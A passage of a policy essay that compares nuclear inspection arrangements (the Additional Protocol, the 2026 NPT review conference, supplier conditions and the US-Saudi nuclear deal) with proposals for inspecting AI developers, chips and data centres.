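Vietnam's UN ambassador, Do Hung Viet, presided over the 2026 conference and circulated a draft early to leave time for bargaining. *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), an unofficial and unverified comparison of two of the drafts, reproduces their paragraphs on the Protocol. In the 13 May version, the passage opened with the "voluntary, sovereign decision of each State". The 17 May version opened by stressing the importance of the model Protocol and called protocols "very important instruments", and the drafters moved the sovereignty clause down into the paragraph that encouraged states to join. Both versions included the phrase about the enhanced standard "for that State". If the comparison is accurate, the drafters changed the emphasis, but the substance was the same as in 2010.

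The debate on 18 May helps explain why objectors guard this wording so closely. The United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), a machine transcript, records Australia, Japan and several European states asking to add "in conformity with all the provisions of the Treaty" to a sentence about access to nuclear technology. Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, replied that such edits could give an impression of "conditionality" on the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Brazil also opposed conditions. Neither was discussing the Protocol at that point, but the same worry applies to it. If inspection that is now optional became the official standard, governments selling reactors could more easily refuse to sell to states that had not accepted it.

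On 21 May, Viet cut the operative text from 93 paragraphs to 45 (Elbahtimy, 2026, *One Day To Go*), and he cut it further at midnight. The last draft still had one paragraph in brackets, which included the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the American delegation insisted on keeping a reference that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept it and objected that Viet had dropped earlier language condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

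On 22 May, Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the draft to a decision. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) explains that doing so would have forced the United States or Iran to block it publicly. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes all three failures to regional disputes and argues that review conferences should not focus on such disputes. Elbahtimy thinks several other disagreements could also have blocked the draft, which by then few of the treaty's traditional supporters much wanted.

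Neither he nor Flatoff and Kimball list the Protocol among the disputes that kept the conference from reaching consensus. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make inspection compulsory by consensus, because even undisputed wording is lost when the rest of the document fails. The next conference is in 2031, so the 2010 formula will remain the latest agreed text for at least 21 years. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu stressed afterwards that members' existing legal obligations remained.

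### What the Security Council asked for

The Security Council can bind every UN member without waiting for signatures. In September 2009, at a meeting chaired by President Obama, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1887, which "calls upon all States to sign, ratify and implement an additional protocol". The Council normally writes "decides" and invokes Chapter VII of the UN Charter when it means to bind governments, and it did neither in Resolution 1887. Protocols entered into force no faster in the next two years than they had in 2007, and the pace then halved. The appeal may have hurried a few governments, but it had no visible effect on the overall pace of adoption.

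In Resolution 1737 of December 2006, which also imposed sanctions, the UN Security Council decided that Iran must give the IAEA the access it requested to verify a halt to enrichment and to resolve open questions. The same paragraph only called upon Iran to ratify the Additional Protocol promptly, as did Resolution 1929 of 2010. An order to ratify would in effect have told Iran's parliament how to vote. The binding demand for access did not succeed either. Inspectors regained their wider access only through the 2015 nuclear deal, a trade under which Iran resumed applying the Protocol. The sanctions probably gave Iran a reason to negotiate.

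### Two newer treaties

Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan signed a treaty in 2006 that keeps nuclear weapons out of Central Asia. Article 8 requires each of them to bring an Additional Protocol into force within 18 months of the treaty taking effect, which it did in March 2009, so the deadline was September 2010.

This is a real mandate, but four of the five states already had protocols in force by March 2009. The fifth, Kyrgyzstan, brought its protocol into force in November 2011, fourteen months late, and the treaty has no penalty for lateness. The clause may have prompted Kyrgyzstan to act. Some of the other governments may also have concluded their protocols with it in mind, since negotiators had agreed on the text by 2002. None of the five was determined to refuse a protocol.

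The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty, had to attract a much wider group. It requires members without nuclear weapons to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but not all of them need the Protocol. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* describes two exceptions. A member that had a protocol, or something equivalent, in force when the treaty took effect on 22 January 2021 must keep it. A nuclear-armed state that joins must also accept inspection that can give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, which in practice means at least the Protocol.

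A state that had already volunteered for the protocol must therefore keep it, while a state that had refused can join the ban treaty without accepting the protocol. Brazil, which has no protocol and objects to making it the standard, helped lead the push for the treaty and signed it on the first day. Requiring the protocol of every member would probably have driven away some of the treaty's sponsors. The strictest inspection rule applies to the nuclear-armed states, and none of them has joined.

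### Changing a default

The IAEA had more success with a smaller reform, the revision of the small quantities protocol. Under the original text, a state with very little nuclear material kept its comprehensive agreement but suspended most of the inspection provisions. The state did not have to send the agency an opening inventory, and inspectors had no ordinary right to check that the state still qualified.

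In September 2005, the IAEA's Board revised the standard text of the small quantities protocol. Under the revised text, a state must provide an inventory of its nuclear material and tell the agency as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and inspectors can visit. States that have or plan a nuclear facility no longer qualify for the protocol.

The Board could insist on the new text only for new applicants. A state with the old text kept it until its government agreed to an exchange of letters with the agency. The Board approved Saudi Arabia's small quantities protocol in June 2005, three months before the rewrite. Saudi Arabia kept the old terms while it built a research reactor, and gave up the protocol only at the end of 2024. In 2020, the IAEA's Director General wrote to the roughly thirty states still on the old text to ask them to change. Eleven were still on it at the end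 of 2025.

That is much better than the 44 states without an Additional Protocol, though the comparison overstates the reform's success, because most of these states have almost nothing to inspect and an exchange of letters is easier than ratifying a new agreement. Even so, the agency needed more than twenty years to get this far with a change that few governments had strong reasons to resist. A new default applies immediately to everyone who signs later, but earlier signatories keep the old terms unless they agreed in advance that someone else could change them.

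States let the IAEA Board update the Additional Protocol's equipment lists without each state's consent. An AI agreement would need a similar power far more, because the technology changes so fast. If the founding members accept weak inspection and make later updates depend on each member's consent, the members with the most to hide could keep the weak version longest.

### Mandates with a market behind them

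The mandates above gave reluctant states little in return for accepting the Protocol. One explanation for their modest results is that a mandate works when it is tied to something states or companies want. The best nuclear evidence for this is EU membership. The countries that joined from 2004 onwards all accepted the EU's joint Protocol. Some had already signed one on their own, so membership does not deserve all the credit, but candidates could not join the EU's market without accepting the inspections, and none turned down membership to avoid the Protocol.

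The EU now applies similar pressure to AI companies. Its Artificial Intelligence Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that companies place on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. The companies' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

The office can demand documents and, if these do not settle whether the company complies, evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission must give its reasons and set a deadline, much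 as the IAEA must for complementary access. The Commission can then order changes to the model, restrict it, or withdraw it from the market.

A company that breaks the rules, withholds documents or refuses access for an evaluation can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Unlike the IAEA, which can only report a refusal, the Commission can fine a company for refusing, without first proving what the company wanted to hide.

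The powers are too new to show how a company would respond to a demand it strongly disliked. Some evidence comes from July 2025, when the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for meeting the Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused but stayed in the European market, where the law still applies to the models it offers.

This form of inspection has clear limits. The article on evaluations gives the Commission access to models but no right to count chips in a data centre. A company could keep its most capable model out of Europe or use it only for its own research, and in either case the Act would have much less force. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover a government's secret training run, which would worry other governments most.

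In 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring outside audits of AI developers. An auditor normally works under contract to the company and checks it against a set of requirements, whereas the European Commission can open an evaluation on its own initiative. How much an audit reveals therefore depends on who chooses the auditor, which records and models the auditor can see, and whether the state receives the full findings. The law's advantage over the voluntary White House Accord is that companies cannot opt out. But one state has less leverage than the EU, and Congress could override its law.

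### A draft treaty on superintelligence

A law that depends on market access cannot reach a country that builds AI for itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would cover such countries. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, and they want to stop its development until it can be made safe, possibly for decades.

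The draft treaty would require members to ban new training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. The EU's law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 carries systemic risk, but still permits the training. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present and give written approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and continuously monitored facility. An unmonitored user with 16 H100s could reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24. Members would also have to restrict research into better training methods, because better methods would make any fixed limit on computation less effective each year.

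The draft solves the problem that held up the small quantities protocol. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could amend the treaty for all members, and the head of a technical body could change urgent thresholds for thirty days without waiting for the Council. Other governments might be unwilling to accept in advance whatever the two countries later agreed, including limits on their own industries.

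Inspection of suspected sites has the opposite weakness, because the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. Members could request a "challenge inspection", and if the Council approved it by consensus, the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. No member of the convention has ever requested one. The United States and China would partly make up for the veto with their own intelligence and their permanent inspectors at declared sites, but neither could force the other to open a hidden site.

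A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The NPT requires only three months' notice and does not require a departing state to surrender anything. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty. If there was credible evidence that any country was trying to build superintelligence, a member could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. These are meant as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions. The member would have to explain the action publicly, and the Council would review it, possibly after the damage was done.

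A treaty does not normally bind a country that has not accepted it, so Scher and colleagues base this part on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which they argue may have to include pre-emptive action. Many governments and lawyers would dispute that, because the Charter refers to an armed attack and a training run is not one.

The draft cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. But inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites more than a year later, and the attacks contributed to the failure of the 2026 review conference. One way a strike campaign can end under the draft is for the treaty's members to certify that the dangerous work has stopped, but after Iran they cannot assume that inspectors would be let in to check.

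Access to chips would be a strong reason to join for most countries, which cannot make advanced chips. It would matter much less to the United States, whose firms design most of these chips, and less to China, which is building its own supply chain. For these two, the reason to join would have to be confidence that the other had stopped. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

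## Tying nuclear supply to the Protocol

The draft treaty on superintelligence would let members trade advanced AI chips with one another but would normally forbid sales to anyone else. Nuclear exporters have applied similar pressure since the 1970s. Few countries can build a power reactor or make its fuel without foreign help, so an exporting government can impose a supply condition, refusing to license a sale until the buyer accepts inspection.

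Some exporters ask only for inspection of what they sell, so IAEA inspectors visit the imported reactor and track its fuel. An exporter that requires the Additional Protocol makes the buyer open its mines, laboratories and component factories as well, even for a single reactor. The buyer concludes the Protocol with the IAEA, not the seller, so the Protocol remains in force even if the buyer later changes supplier.

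### When a buyer accepts

A buyer accepts inspection if the offer that requires it, after allowing for the burdens of inspection, is still better than the best offer that doesn't. Those burdens are mainly officials' time, the risk to commercial secrets and the political difficulty of accepting something that a neighbour refuses; little of the burden is financial. A government that wants to keep the option of building a weapon would also lose that option. The best offer without inspection may be a reactor from another country or a gas power station.

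Suppose, with invented numbers, that Seller A's reactor is worth $10 billion to a country after the purchase price, and that the government would give up $4 billion to avoid the Protocol. If A is the only seller, the country's alternative is a gas plant worth $2 billion. A's offer is worth $6 billion with the Protocol, so the country accepts. It would accept as long as avoiding the Protocol was worth less than $8 billion to it.

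Now Seller B offers a slightly worse reactor, worth $9 billion, and does not ask for the Protocol. The country compares $6 billion with $9 billion and buys from B.

| Who requires the Protocol | A's offer ($bn) | B's offer ($bn) | Gas plant ($bn) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the only seller | 10 − 4 = 6 | none | 2 | Buys from A, with inspection |
| A but not B | 10 − 4 = 6 | 9 | 2 | Buys from B, without inspection |
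| Both | 10 − 4 = 6 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 2 | Buys from A, with inspection |
| Neither | 10 | 9 | 2 | Buys from A, without inspection |

A can win back the sale by cutting its price by more than $3 billion, by persuading B to require the Protocol too, or by dropping its own requirement. Dropping the requirement is easiest, but then nobody inspects, and A makes the same sale it would have made if both sellers had required the Protocol. A therefore loses nothing by agreeing with B that both will require it. B sells nothing under that agreement, so B has a reason to break it.

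The cost of inspection to the buyer matters as much as the presence of a rival supplier. If the Protocol cost this country only $0.5 billion, A's offer would be worth $9.5 billion and would beat B's even without a common rule. Supply conditions work best on governments that have little objection to inspection, and these are rarely the governments that cause concern.

The test also explains why exporters argue so much about what their competitors would do. By insisting on the Protocol, A loses both the sale and the inspection if B's offer is real, but can get both if B would never deliver. The buyer has a strong incentive to make B's offer look real.

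### What the exporters agreed among themselves

In 1979 Argentina bought a reactor from West Germany although Canada had bid lower. The usual explanation is that Canada wanted inspection of every nuclear plant in Argentina and West Germany did not, so Argentina paid extra to avoid the condition.

The exporters already had a forum for preventing this. They had formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group now has 48 member governments, including Russia and China. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences.

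In 1992 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to sell reactors, fuel and other specialised nuclear items to states without nuclear weapons only if those states had comprehensive safeguards. The United States had required this by law since 1978, but some of its competitors had not. Most potential buyers belonged to the NPT, which already required them to have a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA, so the rule added nothing to their obligations. Its main targets were the few countries outside the treaty, chiefly India, Pakistan and Israel, and none of them has accepted comprehensive safeguards.

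Two members later weakened the rule for their partners. China joined the group in 2004 and went on building reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an older agreement covered them. The United States, which wanted closer ties with India, persuaded the group to exempt India in 2008. In return, India opened the reactors it classed as civilian to inspectors and accepted a much narrower version of the Protocol. No American company has sold India a reactor since, according to *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) by Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association.

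In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed extending the 1992 rule to the Protocol, so that from the following year only states that had signed the Protocol could import equipment for civil nuclear programmes. The group decides by consensus, so Argentina and Brazil, which were members without a protocol, could block a rule that would have affected them. The group has never adopted the rule. If Russia or France sells an ordinary power reactor today, the guidelines require the buyer to have comprehensive safeguards but not the Protocol.

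In 2011 the members did agree on a stricter rule for uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, the technologies that can produce bomb material. They should authorise such exports only if the buyer has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. "Pending this", the buyer can instead apply suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional arrangement that the agency's Board has approved. That wording suits Brazil and Argentina, which inspect each other's nuclear plants, and it sets no deadline for bringing the Protocol into force. The guidelines already discouraged sales of these technologies, so few buyers have had to meet the rule.

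### Buyers who hardly minded

Australia announced in 2005 that it would sell uranium to states without nuclear weapons only if they had the Protocol. The condition lost Australia little business, because Japan, South Korea and the countries of western Europe, which were among its main customers, already had protocols in force by then. Australia mines roughly a tenth of the world's uranium, so a buyer that disliked the condition could turn to a larger producer, such as Kazakhstan. It's hard to find a country that accepted the Protocol because of Australia's condition.

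Australia relaxed its policy when it wanted to supply India. For decades it had refused to sell uranium to countries outside the NPT, but in September 2014 it signed a supply agreement with India, weeks after India's narrow protocol took effect.

The best evidence for supply conditions comes from the United Arab Emirates. American companies can sell reactors or fuel to a country only if its government has a 123 agreement with the United States, named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The law sets nine conditions for these agreements, including comprehensive safeguards but not the Protocol. In its 2009 agreement, the Emirates also promised to give up enrichment and reprocessing and to adopt the Protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*. The country signed its protocol in 2009 and brought it into force in December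 2010, before construction of its first reactor began.

A South Korean company won the contract, but its reactor design drew on American technology, and it depended on the United States for parts and know-how. The sale therefore still needed an American agreement, which let the United States set conditions on a reactor it was not selling.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the condition. In 2008, before it had the agreement, the Emirates announced that it would forgo enrichment and reprocessing and conclude a protocol, hoping to reassure foreign partners. Inspection was probably a small burden for this buyer, and may even have benefited it. The American agreement was still useful because it turned the announced policy into a legal commitment, and a later Emirati government might have changed its mind.

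The agreement lets the Emirates reopen it if another state in the region gets better terms. In *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent*, the Council on Foreign Relations asks whether the Emirates might now want a similar relaxation. Renegotiating with Washington would put the ban on enrichment at risk, but it would not by itself let the Emirates drop the Protocol.

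### Egypt's Russian reactors

Egypt refuses to accept the Protocol as long as Israel stays outside the NPT. In 2015 Egypt agreed to buy four large reactors from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, for a site at El Dabaa on the Mediterranean coast, and Russia offered a loan of $25 billion to finance most of the cost. Russia did not make the Protocol a condition, and the suppliers' guidelines did not require it to. Egypt's choice matches the second row of the table, with Russia as Seller B offering unusually generous terms.

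Nobody can tell whether Egypt would have accepted the Protocol if every exporter had insisted on it. *What to Know About the US Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (2026), from the American advocacy group J Street, treats Egypt and Turkey as a warning, arguing that both turned to Russia because they had no negotiated 123 agreement with the United States, but the dates do not fit this well. Egypt had an American agreement from 1981 to 2021, so it was still in force when Egypt chose Russia in 2015. Turkey has had the Protocol in force since 2001, so a wish to avoid inspection does not explain its choice of Russia.

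Rosatom prefers contracts in which it also supplies fuel for the life of the reactor. A country with guaranteed fuel has a weaker case for building an enrichment plant, so Russia's commercial terms may partly serve the purpose of a nonproliferation condition. However, they do not help inspectors find undeclared sites.

### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

The United States and Saudi Arabia have discussed nuclear cooperation since 2008. For most of that time they reached no deal, so the American condition held. Just Security's *How Congress Should Judge a Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* attributes the repeated failures to disagreements over enrichment and reprocessing, the Protocol, and the role of American industry.

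Congress supported the condition. Marco Rubio, then a senator, wrote a bill with Edward Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing. The bill failed, but a provision in the 2020 defence act requires a president who seeks a new 123 agreement without the Protocol to justify it to Congress. The Trump administration sent Congress its justification in November 2025. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2026), the administration argued that a special inspection agreement and the central role of American companies in the Saudi programme would provide enough verification.

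Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the deal on 20 July 2026, and the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed it on 22 July. Rubio, by then Secretary of State, backed it. The deal lasts 30 years and does not require the Protocol. It relies instead on a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out. The agency's Board must approve this agreement before any joint nuclear work begins.

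The bilateral agreement copies a lot from the Protocol. Saudi Arabia must describe each building on the "covered sites", where joint work takes place, and report its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit those sites at short notice and take environmental samples. The two texts differ mainly in where inspectors can go, according to a comparison by the Arms Control Association, which opposes the agreement.

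| | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal notice for a visit | 24 hours, or 2 if inspectors are already on site | The same |
| Where the visits take place | Nuclear sites, other declared places and, to resolve questions, anywhere else | Covered sites |
| Uranium mines and mills | Included | Apparently excluded if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Centrifuge research without nuclear material | Declared if the state funds or controls it | Outside the agreement unless it takes place on a covered site |
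| A question that a visit does not settle | The agency can ask to go elsewhere | The two governments consult the agency on what to do |

The last row is the most important. Under the Saudi arrangement, inspectors could establish what happens to American equipment but would have no right to visit a suspicious building elsewhere, just as they had none in Iraq before 1991. The association also objects that the agreement omits wide-area environmental sampling, but this objection is weaker because the IAEA cannot yet use that method under the Protocol either.

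The deal also lets the two governments agree in writing to enrichment in Saudi Arabia after a two-year joint study, although Trump has said that it does not allow enrichment. A plant using American technology could then enrich uranium to 5 per cent, which is enough for most power reactors, and to 20 per cent after a further study. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons. Reports describe a possible "black box" plant that Americans would build and run, so that Saudi staff would never handle the centrifuges. The administration has classified two side letters on how the deal will work, and they may contain the details.

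**The arguments for the deal.** Rubio argues that the deal keeps Saudi Arabia from building its programme with China or Russia. The law firm Steptoe, in *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, expects that if the agreement collapsed, Saudi Arabia would probably seek cooperation with China or other suppliers that have imposed fewer restrictions. Richard Nephew, a former American official who worked on Iran sanctions, makes a more qualified case in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026). He gives weight to the 5 per cent limit and to the requirement that the study consider proliferation risks, but he still worries about cheating and precedent.

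Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have looked for a middle course. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement*, written during the Biden administration's talks, accepts that cooperation could benefit both countries, but only if it does not increase the risk of proliferation. Its article on the signed deal is *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026).

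Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has called the Saudi deal's inspection terms satisfactory even without the Protocol, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*. His opinion deserves attention because his inspectors would do the work. He may well be right about the American-supplied plants, but the terms contain no substitute for the Protocol's search for undeclared activity, so his judgement doesn't settle what inspectors could learn about the rest of the country.

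The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) opposes the agreement partly because the Saudi crown prince said in 2018 that his country would build a nuclear bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. It also argues that Iran is less likely to accept the Protocol and a long halt to enrichment if Saudi Arabia is bound by neither, and that other exporters may copy the American exception to the 2011 rule, including for states hostile to the United States.

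American lawyers might answer that the deal is not an exception, because the 2011 rule accepts suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA "pending" a protocol and the agency's Board would have to approve this one. That reading is weak, since "pending" normally implies that a country intends to adopt the Protocol, and Saudi Arabia has refused it. The administration's published assessment of the deal does not discuss the rule.

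Trump sent the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement to Congress on 24 August. A 123 agreement of this type takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless both houses pass a resolution against it, and the president can veto that resolution. Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced a resolution of disapproval on 15 October, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

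The Senate had not voted as of 4 December 2026, when ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) reported that a vote could come within days or slip to the following week. Aides from both parties expected a close result but doubted that opponents could override a veto. Unless a resolution to block it succeeds in both houses, the agreement could take effect after 14 December. Trump has also said that the agreement depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel by joining the Abraham Accords, but its text does not mention this.

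### Rival sellers and the seller's own interests

Saudi Arabia had other sellers to choose from, as its nuclear company asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean firms to bid on its first two power reactors. For these reactors, Rubio's warning about competitors is plausible, because the suppliers' guidelines do not require the Protocol and Russia has already sold reactors to Egypt without requiring it.

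The warning is much less convincing for enrichment. Russia and China belong to the group that adopted the 2011 rule, and neither has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology despite existing nuclear cooperation with the kingdom. FDD (2026) found no public evidence in September that either had offered it. Rosatom has a commercial reason not to offer it, because a customer that makes its own fuel buys less from Russia. The United States did not insist on the rule, even though Russia and China shared it and it covered the most dangerous technology.

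The United States therefore relaxed its condition before any competitor had won the contract, and it had reasons of its own to do so. The framework the two governments announced in November 2025 called American companies the kingdom's nuclear "partners of choice". The deal calls for Westinghouse AP1000 reactors, a project worth tens of billions of dollars, according to The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*. The administration is also aiming for 20 nuclear business deals around the world, according to an Associated Press report in PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*.

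The commercial gain is uncertain. Saudi Arabia can add foreign firms to the list of approved suppliers if the United States agrees, and the Arms Control Association expects American reactors to cost more and take longer to build than Russian or South Korean ones.

Strategy probably mattered too. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Saudi Arabia is one of Washington's main partners in the region. Semafor's *Democrats prepare to resist Saudi nuclear deal* reports that Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, suspects the administration may be using the deal "to pay the Saudis to do something in the region". He offers no proof, but in this case, as with India's exemption in 2008, the United States wanted a partner more than it wanted that partner to accept the standard inspections.

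An exporter that wants several things from a buyer will give up one to get another, and the buyer can predict which it will give up. Saudi Arabia refused the Protocol for more than a decade without losing the prospect of American reactors, and in 2026 it obtained better terms than it had been offered earlier.

### Leverage after delivery

Once a reactor is running, the buyer has most of what it wanted. The seller can still withhold fuel, spare parts and servicing, but these are worth much less than the reactor, and other firms can often provide them. In the invented example, suppose A's fuel and servicing are worth $1 billion more to the country than the next-best supplier's. If A only now demands the Protocol, at a cost of $4 billion to the country, the country will change supplier.

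India did much the same at Tarapur. American companies built two reactors there in the 1960s, and the United States promised to supply their fuel until 1993. The 1978 law then forbade nuclear exports to states without comprehensive safeguards, which India refused to accept. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, and China and Russia did so later. India kept the reactors running and never accepted inspection of its whole programme.

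The Emirati agreement avoided this problem because the Protocol came before the reactors. The Saudi arrangement follows the same order at the sites it covers, since the Board must approve the inspection agreement before joint work starts. But adoption of the rest of the Protocol would depend on persuading Saudi Arabia later.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Markey and Merkley have promised to keep trying to stop the Saudi nuclear deal or add restrictions. Congress could make export licences depend on Saudi Arabia adopting the Protocol, as it once made licences for China depend on a certificate that China was meeting nonproliferation conditions. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects the agreement to take effect in December but warns that the new Congress could make it difficult to carry out.

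The pressure would be strongest before the first shipment. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the joint study recommends against enrichment, Saudi Arabia will be free to pursue it after ten years, alone or with another country. By then American firms may have built the reactors, and Washington could do little more than threaten to stop supplying fuel and parts.

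## Tying AI chips and cloud access to inspection

AI suppliers look better placed to demand inspection than reactor sellers ever were, because their customers have fewer alternatives. A country that dislikes the terms on an American reactor can buy a Russian or South Korean one, but it has fewer places to go if it dislikes the terms on an Nvidia chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The United States has used this position repeatedly since 2022, mostly to keep chips from China and seldom to get inspectors into data centres.

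### Who could set the conditions

The supply chain starts with the machines that print circuits onto silicon, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced kind. It could limit sales to factories that report how many AI chips they make and let inspectors check the count. Inspectors could then compare that total with what data centres later declare. The machines also need regular servicing, so ASML keeps its influence over buyers after the sale. So far governments have used this influence only to block sales.

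TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It could record each chip in a register under its own ID and refuse to make chips for designers who won't keep their entries up to date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register of this kind, with a record of each chip's successive owners and identity checks on buyers. The register would be part of a system that could halt dangerous training runs, though the paper doesn't claim that the political will for it exists. American rules already require a narrower check, in which chip factories must establish whether the company ordering an advanced chip has approval to design one.

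Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, could build location reporting into them, write on-site checks into its contracts, and withhold software updates from a site that refuses the checks. A government can require the same measures as conditions of its export licences, along with site security such as guards, staff vetting and protection against hackers.

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud providers keep the chips and rent out computing time. A provider can check who its customers are, see roughly how many chips a job uses, and report large training runs. Belfield describes a more private method, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

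In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report large training jobs. A year later, before the department had adopted the rule, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, in January 2025. The rule let eighteen close partners buy AI chips fairly freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Each of the remaining countries, which made up most of the world, could buy about 50,000 of the advanced chips of that time through 2027. A government could double its country's limit by signing a security agreement with the United States.

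Companies that wanted to build larger data centres in these countries could apply to become "validated end users". They had to meet security standards similar to those for American government cloud services, report their chip holdings regularly and accept on-site reviews by American officials. A company based in a partner country could place no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one of the countries in between.

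This was an exchange of inspection access for supply, and the closest that AI policy has come to the supply conditions in nuclear trade. But the inspectors would have been American and would have looked for smuggled chips and weak security.

The main duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Much of the public complaint concerned the allowances and the ranking of friendly countries, so it gives little indication of whether buyers would have accepted the visits.

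The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, formally withdrew the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau also abolished the validated-user scheme for data centres. The scheme was older than the diffusion rule, and no general arrangement for offering chips in exchange for site visits has replaced it.

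### Chips for the Gulf

The Trump administration preferred to bargain with one country at a time. The United States had blocked large sales of AI chips to the Gulf because it feared they would reach China. In late 2025 it allowed the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips each, on security and reporting conditions that it described only in general terms.

In July 2026 the United States moved the Emirates into the group of countries with the most generous export terms. The Emirati company G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies operating there can now buy AI chips without a licence. The official reasons include Emirati help in the war against Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The country got better terms because it was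 a useful ally, much as India did from the nuclear suppliers in 2008.

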